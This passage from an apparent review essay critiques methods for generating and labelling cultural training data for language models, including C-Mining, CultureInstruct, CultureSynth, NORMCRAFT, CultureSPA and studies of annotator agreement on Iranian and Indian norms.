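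| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that adding narratives consistently makes the versions more distinct, but their figures support this only for NormAd, where the improvement was just 0.02 for two of the three models. Adding Wikipedia lowered the value for two models, and using all three sources together never raised it. Concrete situations seem to supply something that survey answers lack, but adding more text about a culture did not reliably help. Detecting offensive language is also a narrow test that could miss much knowledge about food or family life.

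### Mining Wikipedia for concepts

Surveys have a fixed list of questions, and someone has to choose among them. *C-Mining* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for seed content without asking a person or a language model what counts as cultural. It uses an encoder, a program that converts a text into a list of numbers that can be treated as a position in space. A multilingual encoder places texts with similar meanings close together, even when they are in different languages, so the English and Chinese articles on mathematics should be neighbours. A Chinese article on *jianghu*, roughly the world of wandering swordsmen and outlaws in Chinese stories, has no close equivalent in English and should be surrounded by other Chinese articles.

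The researchers began with 3 million entries from the English Wikipedia and 1 million each from the Chinese, Japanese, German, French and Spanish ones. They then filtered each language separately:

1. A program removed entries about dates, numbers, measurements and the like.
2. The encoder converted the title and first paragraph of each remaining entry into a position, and a standard algorithm grouped nearby entries into clusters.
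3. For each entry, the researchers calculated the average distance to its five nearest neighbours. They kept the entries whose average was below the median for their cluster, which removes the more isolated half.
4. They scored how well the paragraphs of an article hang together and gave priority to high scores.

The score in step 4 is an entropy, which measures how evenly something is spread. The researchers compute each paragraph's similarity to every paragraph in the article, then divide each similarity by the total so that the shares add up to 1. The entropy of those shares is highest when the paragraph is equally similar to all the others. An article's score is the average entropy of its paragraphs, and a low score should indicate a disconnected list of facts.

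However, the published formula does not adjust for article length. When the shares are equal, the entropy is the logarithm of the number of paragraphs, which is about 1.6 for five paragraphs and 3.0 for 20. A perfectly coherent short article therefore scores lower than a reasonably coherent long one. If Zeng and colleagues applied the formula as written, this step favours subjects that Wikipedia's editors have written about at length.

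The next stage pools the surviving entries from all six languages and clusters them again. Zeng and colleagues keep a cluster if it has at least five entries and its dominance ratio, the share of entries in its most common language, is above 0.8. A cluster of ten with nine Chinese entries stays, but with eight Chinese entries it is dropped, because the ratio is exactly 0.8. A cluster of five has to be entirely in one language, because four out of five is also 0.8.

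The titles and opening paragraphs in the remaining clusters are the seeds. Zeng and colleagues gave the most central entries of each cluster to a large model, Qwen3-235B, and told it to base its questions strictly on them. The result was 50,000 training items in multiple-choice, true-or-false and short-answer formats. Other pipelines go further and draw the answers from source text as well.

The researchers estimate that finding seeds this way costs $11.20 per million entries processed, compared with about $1,750 for having a language model pick the seeds and over $50,000 for having people do it.

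### What the language test can and cannot find

Translators and localisation specialists with native-level command of the languages rated samples of the seeds from 0 to 4 without knowing which method had produced them. A seed earned points if the concept was exclusive to one group, was not part of a universal vocabulary, needed explaining to outsiders, or could be misunderstood across cultures. Technical jargon scored zero. C-Mining's seeds scored higher in all six languages than those from CultureAtlas, an earlier collection based on Wikipedia.

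None of these criteria measures whether the subject matters to people in the culture. An obscure eighteenth-century provincial office could get full marks. The clustering doesn't measure this either, since a group of articles can be in one language because nobody has written about the subject in the others. Articles about minor Japanese railway stations, for instance, might well pass the test.

The 80% rule may exclude famous customs. The Day of the Dead, for example, has articles in many languages, and if the encoder works as intended, these will fall into a mixed-language cluster that the rule excludes. This should help keep out tourist clichés, but it also removes practices that are central to a culture and happen to be known abroad. Everyday habits that have no article never enter the process. Because the ratio only counts languages, a Spanish cluster could be about Spain, Peru or any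 other Spanish-speaking country.

### How much the seeds improved the scores

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on items generated from three sets of seeds and compared the results with those of the untrained model. Random seeds came straight from Wikipedia, and single-language seeds had passed only the first stage of filtering. CulturalBench-Hard is a harder, true-or-false version of the test by Chiu and colleagues, and CultureScope and SAGE are two other tests of cultural understanding.

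| Seeds | CulturalBench-Hard | BLEnD | CultureScope | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added data | 44.62 | 82.63 | 82.07 | 95.01 |
| Random | 43.31 | 81.13 | 83.22 | 96.84 |
| Single-language filtering | 44.83 | 83.38 | 83.39 | 95.16 |
| Full method | 46.98 | 85.81 | 84.38 | 97.57 |

The full method came first on all four tests, which is the best evidence in its favour, but the differences are small. CulturalBench-Hard has 1,228 questions by the paper's count, so the full method's lead of 2.36 points over the untrained model is about 29 questions. Single-language filtering gained 0.21 points, or about three questions. For a score near 45% on a test of this length, the usual margin of error is nearly 3 points either way. The margin is normally narrower when comparing models on the same questions, but training adds variation, because two runs on the same data rarely produce identical scores.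 Zeng and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so the smaller gaps in the table could easily be due to chance.

They also conclude that seed quality is the main reason for the improvement, but random seeds alone produced 1.83 points of the full method's 2.56-point gain on SAGE and about half of the gain on CultureScope. On both tests, much of the benefit apparently came from training on questions of this type, whatever their subject.

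A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved by 6.03 points on CulturalBench-Hard, from 34.75 to 40.78. This gain is more convincing, although data from CultureBank, which draws on online communities, raised the same model's score to 40.13. On BLEnD, the paper reports a gain of 3.13 points, but the scores it lists, 77.12 and 80.94, differ by 3.82. The error understates the gain and so doesn't weaken the argument, but it is a reason to rely on the tables rather than the text.

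The evidence for the 80% threshold is weaker than it seems. Zeng and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 and found that models did best at 0.8. They attribute the drop at 1.0 to overly strict filtering. But their rule requires the ratio to exceed the threshold, and no ratio can exceed 1, so a threshold of 1.0 should reject every cluster. The result at 1.0 therefore does not show whether a stricter but usable threshold, such as 0.9, would have worked better than 0.8. The paper also describes no separate set of questions for choosing the threshold. If the researchers chose it by its scores on the four tests above, those scores are slightly inflated.

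When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the *CultureLLM* method, the model's score rose by 4.24 points on CulturalBench-Hard but fell by 2.37 on BLEnD, which tests knowledge of everyday life. One would expect a drop on BLEnD because the method's seeds come from surveys and contain opinions but hardly any customs. However, Zeng and colleagues were testing a competitor's method, and they again report only one run.

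### Do seeds drift when a generator expands them?

A generator can also produce its own seeds. *Self-Instruct* (2022), an early and influential version of this approach for general-purpose training data, started with tasks written by people and added the tasks the model generated to the pool of examples for later rounds. The paper recommends a diverse starting set because it leads to more diverse output.

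Zeng and colleagues warn that expanding cultural data too much "often regresses to dominant Western perspectives", even if the original seeds were good. This is one of their main reasons for mining seeds instead. The regression is plausible, because if each round's output leans slightly towards what the training text mentioned most, and the next round imitates that output, the lean could grow.

But they assert this without measuring it, and none of their experiments expands seeds over several rounds. The source they cite, *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* (2024), measures how natural models' vocabulary and grammar are in English, French and Chinese. It provides good evidence that models can write unnatural Chinese, but it does not involve seeds and provides little evidence about which customs a model would choose to write about.

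*C-Mining* comes closest to testing for Western bias in its comparison with CultureSPA, which it describes as a self-improvement method. Training on CultureSPA's data lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on CulturalBench-Hard from 34.75 to 30.18. Zeng and colleagues treat this drop as a sign of the bias, but the same data raised the scores on BLEnD and CultureScope by about 1.6 points each. A lower score also would not show that the data had become more Western, since repetitive or wrong items would have the same effect.

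Other research supports parts of the claim. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained repeatedly on generated text lost variety in vocabulary, grammar and meaning. However, the models were retrained in each round, whereas seed expansion usually changes only the prompt. The experiments also don't show what the text narrows towards. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that it narrows towards the norms of English-speaking and wealthy populations.

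Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, gave survey questions to five OpenAI models, and all the models' answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. These were single answers, so they show the models' default but not whether items drift towards it as a seed set is expanded. The default can also change with the language of the question. In the debate study by Tan and colleagues, everyday questions in Chinese produced answers that leaned towards East Asia far more often than towards the West. If expansion pulls items back to a model's default, seeds in Chinese might drift towards a different default from seeds in English.

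A simple experiment could measure the drift. A team could start with 50 items written by people in Kenya and have a model expand them for five rounds, using each round's output as the seeds for the next. In a parallel run, every round would start from the original 50. Kenyan reviewers who don't know which round an item came from would mark it as fitting life in Kenya, fitting almost any country, or assuming Western habits. A steady rise in Western assumptions in the first run but not in the parallel one would support the claim. If only the generic items increased, the data would be getting blander without becoming more Western. Until someone runs such a test, returning to the human-written seeds in every round is a sensible precaution that takes almost no extra work.

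## Grounding questions in textbooks, web pages and recorded norms

A seed gives the generator a topic, but the answer may still come from what the model learned in training. With grounding, the generator receives a source text and has to draw both the question and the answer from it.

The sources range from school curricula to search results, but most pipelines follow similar steps:

1. Researchers choose the topics, such as food or religion.
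2. A program finds a passage on the topic, or the researchers supply one.
3. A model writes a question that the passage answers.
4. The same model or another one writes the answer from the passage.
5. Programs, models and sometimes people remove faulty or repeated items.

### One passage about Vietnamese food

In *CULTUREINSTRUCT*, Pham, Li and colleagues (2025) turned English web pages into training data. They chose 11 topics, including cuisine, religion and social life, and started with 2.5 billion documents from Dolma, a public collection of text for training language models. A keyword search reduced these to 12 million. A second program then kept the 214,000 documents that most resembled ten existing cultural datasets.

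The researchers generated the questions with Bonito, a model that takes a document and a type of task and produces an exercise with its answer. One passage in the paper lists the characteristic flavours of Vietnamese cuisine, including sugar, chilli, lime and fish sauce, and describes pho as a noodle soup from the north of the country. From this passage, Bonito produced the question "How long does it take to cook Pho?" and the answer "A few minutes". The passage gives no cooking time, and the broth normally simmers for hours.

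Pham and colleagues blamed Bonito's training, which had included many documents on unrelated subjects such as science. They had GPT-4o write 15,400 exercises from 2,200 cultural documents, then trained Bonito further on them. The new version generated a question about the characteristic flavours of Vietnamese cuisine, with an answer copied from the passage. It also generated a sentence to complete, "Pho is a type of noodle soup originating in ...", with the answer "North Vietnam".

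By the researchers' standard, the original Bonito had made another error in stating that pho traditionally comes with a side plate of bean sprouts, basil, lemon wedges and chillies. Many restaurants do serve it roughly that way, but the passage doesn't mention a side plate. A grounding check tests whether the passage supports the answer, so it can reject a true answer, and it will accept a false one if the passage contains the same mistake.

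The new Bonito generated 1.5 million exercises. About 430,000 remained after programs removed near-duplicates and anything that closely matched the tests the researchers planned to use. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B rated 87.07% of the new Bonito's exercises "Excellent". In a manual check, its ratings matched people's only 70.93% of the time, so the 87.07% figure is a rough guide at best.

Training a small model, Qwen2 7B, on the data raised its CulturalBench score from 47.62% to 67.46%. But Pham and colleagues had added several earlier cultural datasets to their own, and they don't report how much of the gain came from the generated exercises.

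### An encyclopedia, a curriculum and a search engine

To find topics that would suit many countries, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CultureSynth*, merged five library classifications, among them the Dewey system and the national systems of China and Japan, into 12 main topics and 130 secondary ones. GPT-4 expanded these into more than 300 narrower topics for each language, with over 1,000 keywords on average. For each keyword, a program retrieved pages from sources such as Wikipedia, in English and in the local language. A model discarded pages without relevant cultural content and extracted up to three pieces of knowledge from each remaining page. It then wrote a question and a detailed answer for each piece, which produced 19,360 pairs in seven languages.

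Two native speakers of each language checked a sample of 120 pairs. They rated 98.8% of the answers as high quality, but they were told to compare each answer with the Wikipedia text, so the figure mainly shows that the answers followed their source. The speakers also marked whether each question was culturally relevant, meaning that its answer would differ between cultures or that it mentioned something specific to one culture. On average 83.9% of the questions passed, but only 71.4% of the Arabic ones and 67.3% of the Korean ones did. The speakers saw no cultural content in about a third of the Korean questions, although a model had approved every source page as having such content.

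Yoo, Cho and colleagues (2026) started with South Korea's national curriculum in *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness*. Their pipeline, CuCu, extracted 357 learning outcomes from the 2022 social studies curriculum and kept the 158 that called for culture-specific knowledge. Models wrote questions for each outcome, and one of the researchers, who grew up and went to school in Korea, edited them by hand.

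The resulting dataset, KCaQA, has 34,128 open-ended question-answer pairs, but they cover only 158 learning outcomes, with 216 pairs for each. Each outcome has three question wordings, and each wording has six versions (three in Korean and one each in English, Chinese and Japanese), which makes 2,844 questions. Four models answered every question at three reading levels.

*NativQA Framework* (Alam, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) takes most of its questions from search engine users. Its program sends a search engine a location and a seed query, such as "visit Baladna Farm in Qatar". It collects the questions under "People also ask", the answers that the search engine extracted from web pages, and links to those pages. It then uses related queries for the next round. The researchers have gathered more than 300,000 question-answer pairs in seven languages, for 39 locations in 24 countries.

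Language models do less in this design, though they can write seed queries and edit answers. Two annotators in Egypt compared 500 search-engine answers with versions edited by GPT-4o and preferred the edited version in most cases. They judged clarity and completeness as well as accuracy, so their preference doesn't show that the edited answers were more often true. An edit can also add claims that don't appear on the linked page.

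*Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* describes a search pipeline that uses GPT-4o throughout, to write the queries, summarise the pages and turn the summaries into labelled training items. The paper states that the model's alignment guarantees that the retrieved content is faithful and trustworthy, but it reports no check of this, and an aligned model can still draw on inaccurate web pages.

### From 10,146 queries to 6,674 examples

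A pipeline can also skip the search and start from norms that earlier projects recorded. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes its norms from NormAd and the Wikipedia-based CultureAtlas. One of these norms, as worded in the finished data, is that removing one's shoes before entering someone's home in Israel is considered respectful.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 expanded each norm into questions and short scenes in which a person has not yet acted, has followed the norm, or has broken it. For the Israeli norm, Claude wrote a scene in which a visitor notices a pile of shoes by a friend's door and pauses before going in. The label for each example is the norm itself. Zhang and colleagues used this data to train a small model to state which norms apply to a scene, so that its output can be given to another model before that model answers a user.

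They report how many items survived each stage:

| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| Queries written from 3,072 norms | 10,146 |
| After checks by Claude and by simple programs | 6,820 |
| After a screen for leftover placeholders | 6,688 |
| After removal of items about laws and official rules | 6,674 |

The first round of checks removed a third of the queries and accounted for nearly all the losses. Claude held back items when the norm had too little information to answer the question. Programs rejected badly formatted items, items that gave away the answer, and labels that applied the norm more widely than the source did. Claude then compared each remaining label with the norm. The 6,674 remaining queries come from 2,258 norms, so about a quarter of the original norms produced nothing usable.

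The researchers used only 1,290 examples in the final training set, and some of these still have faults. Nineteen labels contain the phrase "the seed", left over from the instructions to Claude. Another 521 examples ask for a single statement but have a label with two or three.

To test the review process, Zhang and colleagues had 200 accepted examples from each batch reviewed again. The second verdict matched the first 97% to 99% of the time, and the researchers set aside the examples where the two differed. The review is therefore consistent, but the agreement rate doesn't measure how many labels are true, because the reviewer compared each label with the norm and never considered whether the norm was right. Claude was also explicitly instructed not to fact-check the norms when writing the scenes.

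If a tenth of the recorded norms were wrong, Claude could still write faithful labels for all of them, and the review would pass those labels both times. The writer and the reviewer also belong to the same model family, so they probably share many blind spots. The repeat review covered only accepted examples, so it can't show how many good ones the first review rejected. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these checks measure consistency with the supplied norms and that shared cultural assumptions can go undetected. Testing accuracy would require asking people in Israel whether they recognise the norm about shoes.

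The benefit of the training is also uncertain. When people scored answers to 50 test scenarios, guidance from the trained model raised the share of answers that mentioned the reference norm from 51% to 73%. Guidance from the same model without the training raised it to 75% when the prompt contained three of the examples. The difference between 73% and 75% is too small to be meaningful with so few scenarios, but the test doesn't show that training on 1,290 examples works better than putting three in the prompt.

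### What grounding can repair

The five projects measured quality in such different ways that their results can't be ranked.

| Dataset | Source text | Size | Main quality result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CultureSynth* | Wikipedia and similar pages | 19,360 pairs | Native speakers rated 98.8% of sampled answers high quality against the source |
| KCaQA | Korean social studies curriculum | 34,128 pairs | GPT-5.2 gave an average of 8.56 out of 10 for cultural appropriateness |
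| CultureInstruct | English web pages | 430,000 exercises | Llama 3.1 70B rated 87.07% "Excellent" |
| NativQA | Search results | Over 300,000 pairs | Annotators usually preferred edited answers in a sample from Egypt |
| NORMCRAFT | Recorded norms | 6,674 examples, 1,290 used | Repeat review agreed 97% to 99% of the time |

None of the projects generated the same items with and without source text, so they don't show how much grounding improves accuracy. It is still reasonable to expect an improvement, because a model given a passage about pho is less likely to make up a cooking time. A passage can also supply local details the model never learned, such as the Singaporean habit of reserving tables with tissue packets.

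This benefit depends on how closely the prompt holds the generator to the source text. The strict instructions for Claude in *NORMCRAFT* forbid words such as "common" and "expected" if the source reports only that something happens, and they point out that a norm about following funeral customs doesn't describe them. The answer prompt in *CultureSynth* tells the model to follow the supplied knowledge closely, but also to be as detailed as possible and cover several aspects of the question. When the source contains only a sentence or two, the extra detail has to come from the model's memory.

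Another *CultureSynth* prompt asks for knowledge that shows how a country differs from others. If the page doesn't mention any other country, the model has to explain how the United States differs, "based on your knowledge". The US half of the comparison is then not grounded in the page, and the United States becomes the standard against which the pipeline describes other countries.

A curriculum controls the answers even less, because it lists what students should learn and contains few of the facts. One Korean learning outcome asks students to explore how low birth rates, an ageing population and digital technology have changed daily life. CuCu turned this into a question about how these changes affect life in South Korea and how people should adapt. One published answer states that more families now live with grandparents. Another, at the advanced level, gives the country's 2023 fertility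 rate as 0.78 children per woman, but that was the rate for 2022, and the official figure for 2023 was 0.72. The learning outcome set the question's topic but contains neither claim, so both came from the models.

The questions are often not very specific to Korea. Three of the researchers judged that 118 of the 158 learning outcomes would need only careful translation to work for another culture. Yoo and colleagues present this as an advantage, since other countries could reuse the data. It also means that most of the Korea-specific content has to come from the answers, which have the weakest grounding.

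### Who wrote the source, and for whom

A generator that follows its source perfectly will copy the source's mistakes into its labels. For example, the question prompt in *CultureSynth* includes a sample text about lucky numbers that describes the Japanese festival Shichi-Go-San as Children's Day. Shichi-Go-San is in November, and Children's Day is a separate occasion in May.

Even when it contains no factual mistakes, a national curriculum gives the state's account of a culture, which matters most where that account is disputed. South Korea controls islets that it calls Dokdo and that Japan claims as Takeshima. Yoo and colleagues found that some of the Japanese-language answers in their dataset used the Japanese name, and that some answers in other languages left out details of events such as the March First Movement, a major uprising against Japanese colonial rule. They treat both as signs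 that the language of an answer can shift it away from the Korean perspective.

That is a reasonable standard for a model meant to represent South Korea's position. But the researchers define cultural appropriateness partly as taking the "desired stance" on sensitive subjects, so a high score can reflect agreement with the government as well as knowledge of how Koreans live. A dataset built the same way from Japan's curriculum would presumably prefer the other name. Yoo and colleagues warn that their method can pass on bias or historical revisionism from a curriculum, and that a curriculum covers institutional knowledge rather than a whole culture.

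The source also limits the range of topics. Korean social studies covers history, geography, politics, economics and law, with little on everyday etiquette, such as how to behave at a friend's wedding. Social life makes up only 4.35% of CultureInstruct, the smallest share of any topic, because Pham and colleagues had trouble finding and filtering such material on the public web. Their second filter may have narrowed the range further, since it favoured documents that resembled other researchers' existing datasets.

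Topic lists based on library classifications reflect the priorities of those classifications. The list in *CultureSynth* has separate political science headings for the United States, Europe and Asia but none for Africa. The smaller, manually checked part of the dataset has roughly equal numbers of questions from each of the 12 main topics. Food, clothing, manners and funerals all come under social sciences, so together they get no more than about a twelfth of those questions, about the same share as law.

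Someone has to choose the first queries even when the questions come from search engine users, so this problem can remain. Alam and colleagues extended their collection to 30 more locations by changing the place name in queries written for Qatar, Bangladesh and New York. They removed queries that made sense in only one place, such as one about Bangladesh's 1971 liberation war, but they could not add queries that someone in Libya would think of and someone in Qatar would not. A query that begins with "visit" also tends to find pages written for tourists, and grounding in those pages gives accurate answers to the questions tourists ask.

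The Vietnamese passage has the same slant. It explains what pho is, which people in Vietnam already know, and the question about characteristic flavours suits a reader who has never tried the food. All three examples that *NORMCRAFT* gives to untrained models involve a visitor or guest: the visitor in Israel, a guest in Iraq who follows the host into a side room, and a guest in Iran who has to decide how to respond when the host offers more food. The label for the Iranian scene is to decline politely first and then accept. An Iranian might be just as interested in the host's side, such as how many times to repeat the offer. If the recorded norm covers only the guest, a strictly grounded generator can't write that question, because the source text doesn't contain the answer.

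Defenders of grounding can reply that every dataset has a point of view, and that a documented source at least lets people see what it is. When a model writes an item from memory, nobody can tell whether the claim came from an ethnography, a travel blog or a chance combination of words. A reviewer of a grounded item can check who wrote the source and for which readers, and can remove every item that depends on it if it proves unreliable. NativQA stores a link with each answer and comes with a list of 2,080 web sources that annotators rated very reliable. National curricula are usually public, and teachers, historians and minority groups argue about what they contain.

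This is a strong argument for grounding, provided that the team keeps each item's source and has someone from the culture read it. Rating whole websites is not enough, as Alam and colleagues point out, because a well-known site such as Facebook can host unreliable posts. Having a person read the source is much better for finding errors than for finding missing questions. A reviewer in Hanoi who opens the page behind the pho question can correct an error about the broth, but can't tell from the page which questions about food people in Hanoi would rather have asked.

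## Deciding the right answer

Every item needs a label, which can come from the generator, from a source text or from people who know the culture. The generator's labels cost nothing extra, but they are only as accurate as the model's knowledge of the culture. Labels from a source text are easy to trace, though they repeat the source's mistakes. Native annotators can answer from experience, but they cost more and often disagree, so the team also needs a rule for settling disagreements.

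### Labels the Iranian team requested and discarded

Saffari and colleagues prompted Claude to mark each norm in the Iranian norms dataset as Expected, Normal or Taboo. They never used these labels, which were meant to make Claude more decisive. A model that has to choose a label such as "Taboo" is presumably less likely to write a vague norm, such as "behaving well at a party". The researchers did not test whether this technique worked, but it is easy to copy.

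Three Iranian annotators then labelled every norm independently, and the majority label went into the dataset. They only checked and corrected what Claude had written about the setting and the person acting, because the researchers considered this information factual. This division is sensible, since anyone can see whether a scene takes place in a mosque. Deciding whether something is taboo takes judgement, and people tend to go along with a judgement suggested to them.

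The three annotators, two men and one woman, were all Muslims who had grown up in Iran and were studying at universities abroad. Saffari and colleagues noticed a difference in agreement between the men and the woman, and suggest that gender affects how people see norms about family roles and public behaviour. Under majority vote, the two men outvoted the woman whenever they agreed with each other, including on norms about what women may do.

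### How to measure agreement

Annotators who chose labels at random would still agree some of the time. Fleiss' kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of annotator pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance, given how often the annotators use each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here is an invented example with three annotators and four norms:

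| Norm | Labels given | Share of pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| A | Expected, Expected, Expected | 1 |
| B | Taboo, Taboo, Taboo | 1 |
| C | Expected, Expected, Normal | 1/3 |
| D | Normal, Normal, Expected | 1/3 |

The average in the last column is 0.67. Half of the 12 labels are Expected, a quarter are Normal and a quarter are Taboo, so Pₑ is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.375. Kappa is therefore (0.67 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375), or about 0.47.

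Agreement among the Iranian annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.56, which Saffari and colleagues call moderate. Given how common each label is in the finished dataset, this means any two annotators chose the same label about 72% of the time, compared with about 36% by chance. They agreed most on Taboo (0.76), less on Expected (0.58) and least on Normal (0.38).

More than half of the disagreements were between Expected and Normal. The definitions are probably partly responsible, since annotators can easily differ on whether something is "widely accepted" or "tolerated". The low figure for Normal may therefore be due more to the labelling scheme than to real differences of opinion among Iranians.

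### What a model's labels would have looked like

Saffari and colleagues tested six models on the finished dataset in October 2024. The results suggest what might have gone wrong if a model had supplied the labels.

The paper reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the Taboo label, precision is the share of norms the model marked Taboo that really are taboo, and recall is the share of real taboos that it marked Taboo. In the paper's error analysis, GPT-4o wrongly marked 118 norms as Taboo and missed 115 of the roughly 408 real taboos. It therefore correctly marked about 293 taboos, out of about 411 norms it marked in total. This gives a recall of 0.72 (293/408), a precision of 0.71 (293/411), and an F1 score of about 0.72.

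GPT-4o did better on taboos with a structured English prompt that asked how a person from Iran would label each norm. The table compares its scores on this prompt with the annotators' agreement.

| Label | Share of norms | Annotators' kappa | GPT-4o's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 44.9% | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Normal | 31.1% | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Taboo | 24.0% | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The model did worst on the label that people also found hardest, so some of its errors are probably cases on which Iranians would disagree too. But a score of 0.19 is very low. GPT-4o labelled every Normal norm it missed as either Expected or Taboo, so a dataset with its labels would have lost much of the behaviour that Iranians merely tolerate and made Iran look like a country where nearly everything is either required or forbidden. Two smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, scored zero on Normal when they read the norms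 in Farsi, so they correctly identified none of the more than 500 Normal norms.

GPT-4o sometimes mistakenly applied a rule to people it doesn't cover. For example, it treated reading the Quran and saying Ramadan prayers as expected in Iranian society even of non-Muslims. It also marked "traveling abroad without a spouse's permission" as Expected for women, although the annotators labelled it Taboo.

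The paper reports an average F1 of 0.61 on general norms and 0.55 on norms specific to Iran. However, all its figures for general norms are identical to those for the whole dataset, so 0.61 is probably the score on all norms together. If so, general norms alone must have scored higher, perhaps around 0.65, and the gap is wider than reported. Part of the gap arises because models do badly on the label Normal wherever it appears, and about 36% of the Iran-specific norms have that label, compared with 27% of the general ones.

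None of this measures the discarded labels directly, because Claude, not GPT-4o, wrote both the norms and the labels. Saffari and colleagues don't report how often Claude's labels matched the annotators'. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4o did in 2024. But any team that follows the same procedure will have labels from both the generator and the annotators, and can compare them in a few minutes to see how far to trust the generator.

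### Training a model on its own answers

Some researchers do without human labels. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, trained a model on its own answers to questions it had written. Their method, CultureSPA, uses 260 questions from the World Values Survey as seeds and has four steps:

1. Meta's Llama 3 8B writes 13,000 new survey questions on the survey's 13 topics. Each prompt contains five examples, three from the survey and two that the model wrote earlier.
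2. The model answers every question as a person with "your own set of values", with no country mentioned.
3. It answers again as a person from each of 18 countries.
4. The researchers compare the answers. If naming a country changed the answer, they keep the question with the new answer as its label. This produced 62,127 training examples, just over a quarter of the possible combinations.

Suppose the model answers "somewhat" when asked how much it trusts strangers, but "not at all" when told to answer as a Kenyan. The second answer becomes the label for Kenya, although nobody has asked a Kenyan. The change shows that the model associates Kenya with a different answer, but that answer could be accurate or a stereotype.

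Xu and colleagues argue that changed answers are more likely to be accurate, because an answer that stays the same whatever the country probably reflects the model's default. They tested this by training a model on the unchanged answers instead. It matched real survey responses better only for countries such as Canada, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, and did significantly worse for Asian and African countries. Selecting the changed answers is clearly better than selecting the unchanged ones, but the changed answers may still be wrong.

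The full method raised the average score only slightly, from 66.22 to 67.29, on a scale where 100 means that the model always gives a country's most common survey answer. Scores fell for four of the 18 countries, including Ethiopia (by 1.45 points) and China (by 0.41). Starting from a single seed question per topic gave almost the same average, 67.28, so better questions would probably not have helped much.

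For one of the paper's baselines, the researchers put five real survey answers from the country into each prompt instead of training the model. They chose answers to questions similar to the one being asked. The average was 67.33, almost the same as with training, but the results for individual countries were very different.

| Country | Country named, no training | Trained on its own answers | Real survey answers in the prompt |
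|---|---|---|---|
| China | 65.51 | 65.10 | 71.00 |
| Thailand | 67.08 | 67.74 | 74.26 |
| Bolivia | 60.42 | 62.78 | 68.77 |
| United States | 70.31 | 72.54 | 64.97 |

Real answers lowered the score for the United States, but for China, Thailand and Bolivia they supplied information that the model had not produced on its own. Training a model on its own answers can make it use the information it already has more consistently. If that information is wrong about Ethiopia, the same training makes the wrong answers more likely, and none of the four steps would reveal the problem.

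### One country, several answers

Asking people works better, but it doesn't always produce a single answer. For their dataset about everyday life in India, Madhusudan and colleagues recruited five people from each of five regions, and all 25 answered the same 611 questions. A region was assigned an answer only if at least four of its five people gave equivalent ones. At least one region met that threshold on 515 questions, but all five met it on only 132.

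On those 132 questions, the five regions gave the same answer 52 times, or 39.4%. The paper's abstract presents this as the share of all questions with national agreement, but 52 of 515 is only about 10%. That lower figure is also hard to interpret, because a question can lack a label in a region either because five people there do things differently or because the question is unclear. The matching rule was also strict, counting "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about fabrics for celebrations.

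Many of the differences are real, however. People in the North, West and Central regions of India said shops most often offer discounts at Diwali, while those in the South said Diwali and Pongal, and those in the East said Durga Puja. A dataset that accepts only one answer for all of India would have to mark at least one region's answer wrong.

Madhusudan and colleagues also tested which region's answer a model would choose. They took 79 questions with at least three different regional answers and offered these answers as options without naming the regions. A model with no preference would pick each region about 20% of the time. All eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose Central India (25% to 29%) and North India (22% to 26%) more often than that, and most chose the West and East less often. The researchers suggest the dominance of Hindi in Indian web text and the influence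 of Bollywood as explanations, but they did not test either. A generator that writes labels for "India" would probably favor the same regions.

When the question named the region, only 13% to 21% of the models' answers were fully correct. Most of the rest were partly correct. In a sample from Claude Sonnet 4.5, answers usually lost marks for adding material that was not in the recorded answer, so the low scores are partly due to long-winded answers.

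The same study shows that models can be unreliable even at comparing answers that people have already given. GPT-4o first judged whether answers matched, and human reviewers overruled it in 7.6% of comparisons within a region and 28.9% between regions. The two reviewers agreed perfectly (a kappa of 1.0), but they were judging whether answers meant the same thing, and both could see GPT-4o's verdict, so this kappa doesn't measure how much Indians agree.

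### Is the norm local or universal?

A label also has a scope, the range of places where it holds. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell a local custom from a rule that applies to everyone. Its dataset has 2,348 norms, each tied to one of 49 countries, and 975 that it treats as universal, such as the ban on torture in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

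Liang and colleagues' results depended heavily on how they asked the question. When 21 models labelled each norm as universal or specific, they called local customs universal at most 7.6% of the time. The rate at which they called universal norms specific ranged from 0.2% for Llama 4 Scout to 70% for GPT-4.1. Liang and colleagues then named one country at a time and asked whether the norm was specifically tied to it. The models almost never linked a universal norm to a country, but some linked as many as a third of the local customs to a wrong country.

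Some of the countries counted as wrong answers may be correct. For example, the paper lists as a Chinese custom the taboo against sticking chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, which recalls a funeral rite. Japan has the same taboo, but a model that answers "Japan" gets an error if the recorded country is China. All 21 models made more of these errors with countries from the same part of the world, as one would expect if neighbours share customs. Because the scoring allows only one country per custom, it can't distinguish mistakes from correct answers about shared customs.

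Liang and colleagues also had models assess statements that got a norm's scope wrong. Excluding one model that often refused the task, the models accepted the mistake or gave further wrong guidance 29% to 51% of the time. How well a model had labelled the norms did not predict how well it did on this task (correlation 0.09). So a generator that assigns scope correctly in a dataset may still get it wrong in conversation.

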